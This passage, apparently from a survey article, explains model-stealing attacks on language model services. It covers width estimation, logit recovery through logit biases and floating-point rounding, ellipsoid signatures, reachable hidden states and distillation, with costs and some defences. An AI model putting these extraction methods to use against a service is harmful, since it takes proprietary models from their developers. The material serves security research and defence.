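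On 32 open models, the attack's width estimates were off by 23% on average and exactly right in four cases. For models with at least 3 billion parameters, its depth and size estimates were off by about 53%. The attack recovers no weights, and for models with billions of parameters it needs more than 200 billion tokens, which would cost more than $200,000 at one dollar per million tokens. Restricting the interface has therefore turned an exact measurement costing a few hundred dollars into a rough and expensive estimate.

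A service that hides all probabilities but still lets users set logit biases reveals more. Carlini and colleagues had already shown that an attacker can recover the differences between logits by adjusting the biases and observing which token the model outputs. Their best method took 3.7 queries per logit, compared with 0.25 when the service also returned five log-probabilities. In exact arithmetic, neither method reveals a constant added to all the logits.

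Chen and Gong (2026) also recover this constant in *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition*, using rounding. Suppose two tokens have logits of 30 and 28, and the attacker adds 2 to the first and about 4.0000014 to the second. Just above 32, 32-bit floating-point numbers are too widely spaced to represent the difference, so both results round to 32, and the first token wins if the service breaks ties in that token's favour. If the logits were 29.875 and 27.875, the results would fall just below 32, where the spacing is half as wide, and the second token would win.

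Chen and Gong used token choices alone to recover the whole last matrix of a small model with 64 hidden values and 512 tokens, up to a change of basis. They also recovered logits through three widely used programs for running language models. Their method assumes 32-bit addition and logits that stay the same when the attacker repeats a prompt, which a busy commercial service may not guarantee. An owner can suppress this leak by subtracting the largest logit from all the others before adding the bias.

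### The ellipsoid

Nearly all language models normalise the last hidden vector before multiplying it by *W*, so their outputs lie on an ellipsoid, a stretched and rotated sphere. Suppose the five-token model scales its two hidden values to a combined length of √2, then multiplies the first by 3. Every output must then satisfy

$$\left(\frac{z_1}{3}\right)^2 + z_2^2 = 2 .$$

The hidden values (3, 1) are still possible, but (1, 2) and (2, −1) are not. The outputs now lie on an ellipse within the plane.

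*Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) uses the ellipsoid to identify which model produced an output. The test reverses the last layer's calculation and checks whether the result lies on the sphere. The paper compares four open models, first projecting each model's outputs onto the others' subspaces so that the subspace alone could not identify the source. Each model's own outputs were always closest to its ellipsoid, by several orders of magnitude. The test even distinguished Olmo 2 from its last checkpoint before training finished.

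Finding the ellipsoid from outputs takes far more data than finding the subspace. In *d* dimensions, an ellipsoid's equation has *d*(*d* + 3)/2 unknown coefficients, and each output gives one equation. The five-token model needs two outputs for the plane and five for the ellipse. The costs below assume OpenAI's prices in September 2025 and an interface that allows logit biases:

| Model | Width | Outputs needed | Cost of collecting them |
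|---|---|---|---|
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | 1.2 million | $1,056 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 4,650 (upper estimate) | 10.8 million | $150,699 |
| A 70-billion-parameter model | 8,192 | 33.6 million | $16.5 million |

The attacker must then solve for the coefficients. With the methods Finlayson and colleagues used, this takes time proportional to *d*⁶, so doubling the width multiplies the work by 64. They recovered the ellipsoid of a model with one million parameters and 64 hidden values quite accurately. They also timed the calculation in up to 256 dimensions and extrapolated to thousands of years for a typical 70-billion-parameter model, though they warn against taking this figure too literally.

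Without the ellipsoid, the change of basis between the recovered matrix and the real one could be any invertible matrix, which leaves four unknown numbers in the five-token model. Knowing the ellipse reduces this to a rotation or reflection, described by a single angle. Normalisation therefore gives an attacker extra information about *W*, but only if they can find the ellipsoid, which is currently impractical for large models. This protection is weaker than a cipher's because the work required grows only as a power of the width. Finlayson and colleagues leave open whether someone could produce new points on the ellipsoid without solving for it first.

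### Which hidden states a prompt can produce

The attacker can choose only the tokens in the prompt, not the last hidden vector. This hardly matters for the low-rank attack, because any *d* independent hidden vectors will do, and random prompts normally provide them. Even finding the ellipsoid requires only a large number of different vectors. It takes 33.6 million, far more than the 128,256 possible one-token prompts can supply, but there are enough two-token prompts.

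Discrete tokens are a much bigger obstacle for attacks on deeper layers. The attacks on ReLU and GELU networks compare outputs at almost identical inputs, and an attacker can't make such small changes to a token. Carlini and colleagues give this as one reason those attacks don't carry over to commercial language models, along with attention, normalisation, size and imprecise outputs. They saw no obvious way to extend their own attack beyond the last layer.

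Jiang and Haghtalab proved that an attacker who could feed in arbitrary vectors instead of tokens could produce any hidden vector just before the final normalisation. This depends on each block adding its result to its input. Without that addition, ordinary attention leaves some outputs unreachable for a substantial share of possible weights. To demonstrate the theorem, they found input vectors that made GPT-2 output a 37-word sentence from a 2025 newspaper article, published years after the model was trained. If someone was free to choose the input vectors, then, the fact that a model produced a text doesn't prove that the text was in its training data.

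The theorem doesn't show how to find a suitable input. Someone with the weights can search for one by following gradients, but an extraction attacker doesn't have the weights. The low-rank attack recovers the last layer first, but working backwards from a chosen hidden vector to an input requires all the earlier layers. Even if the attacker calculated the right input vectors, they might not correspond to any sequence of tokens.

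### Copying a model from its answers

An attacker who wants to copy the model's behaviour can avoid all these problems by distillation, which means sending the model ordinary prompts and training another model to produce similar answers. This doesn't require particular hidden-layer values, and hiding the log-probabilities doesn't prevent it.

*Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (Liu and Moitra, 2024) proves that an attacker can copy any low-rank language model using only its responses. The attacker submits the beginning of a text and receives a randomly sampled continuation. A model is low-rank if the probabilities of all continuations after any beginning are a weighted combination of those after a small number of reference beginnings (three for a model of rank three). The attacker estimates the probabilities after the reference beginnings and learns how the weights change with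 each new token.

Small errors in these weights could grow exponentially over a long text, so Liu and Moitra's algorithm corrects them after every token. The number of queries and the running time grow only polynomially with the rank, the vocabulary size, the text length and the required accuracy. The algorithm copies the model's behaviour, but Liu and Moitra don't claim that it recovers the model's parameters.

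This kind of rank is different from the hidden width. A narrow last layer limits the logits for the next token, while Liu and Moitra's condition limits the probabilities of all possible continuations. A transformer can have a narrow last layer and still be far from meeting their condition. Liu and Moitra present their work as a simplified setting for studying language models, but in that setting, a tighter limit on the model's internal state makes its behaviour easier to copy.

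Carlini and colleagues leave open whether stealing weights threatens developers more than distillation already does. Observing commercial services from outside can't answer this or show how much hidden-layer limits protect models. If nobody extracts a commercial model's deeper layers, the reason could be unreachable hidden values, or it could equally be missing log-probabilities, rounding, cost or per-account limits. Researchers can separate these causes only on models they control, where they can change one at a time.

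The ellipsoid doesn't help an owner detect distillation either. It identifies the weights of one particular last layer, and a copy trained on the original model's answers has its own last layer. A rival's model could give nearly the same answers as the original without matching its ellipsoid.
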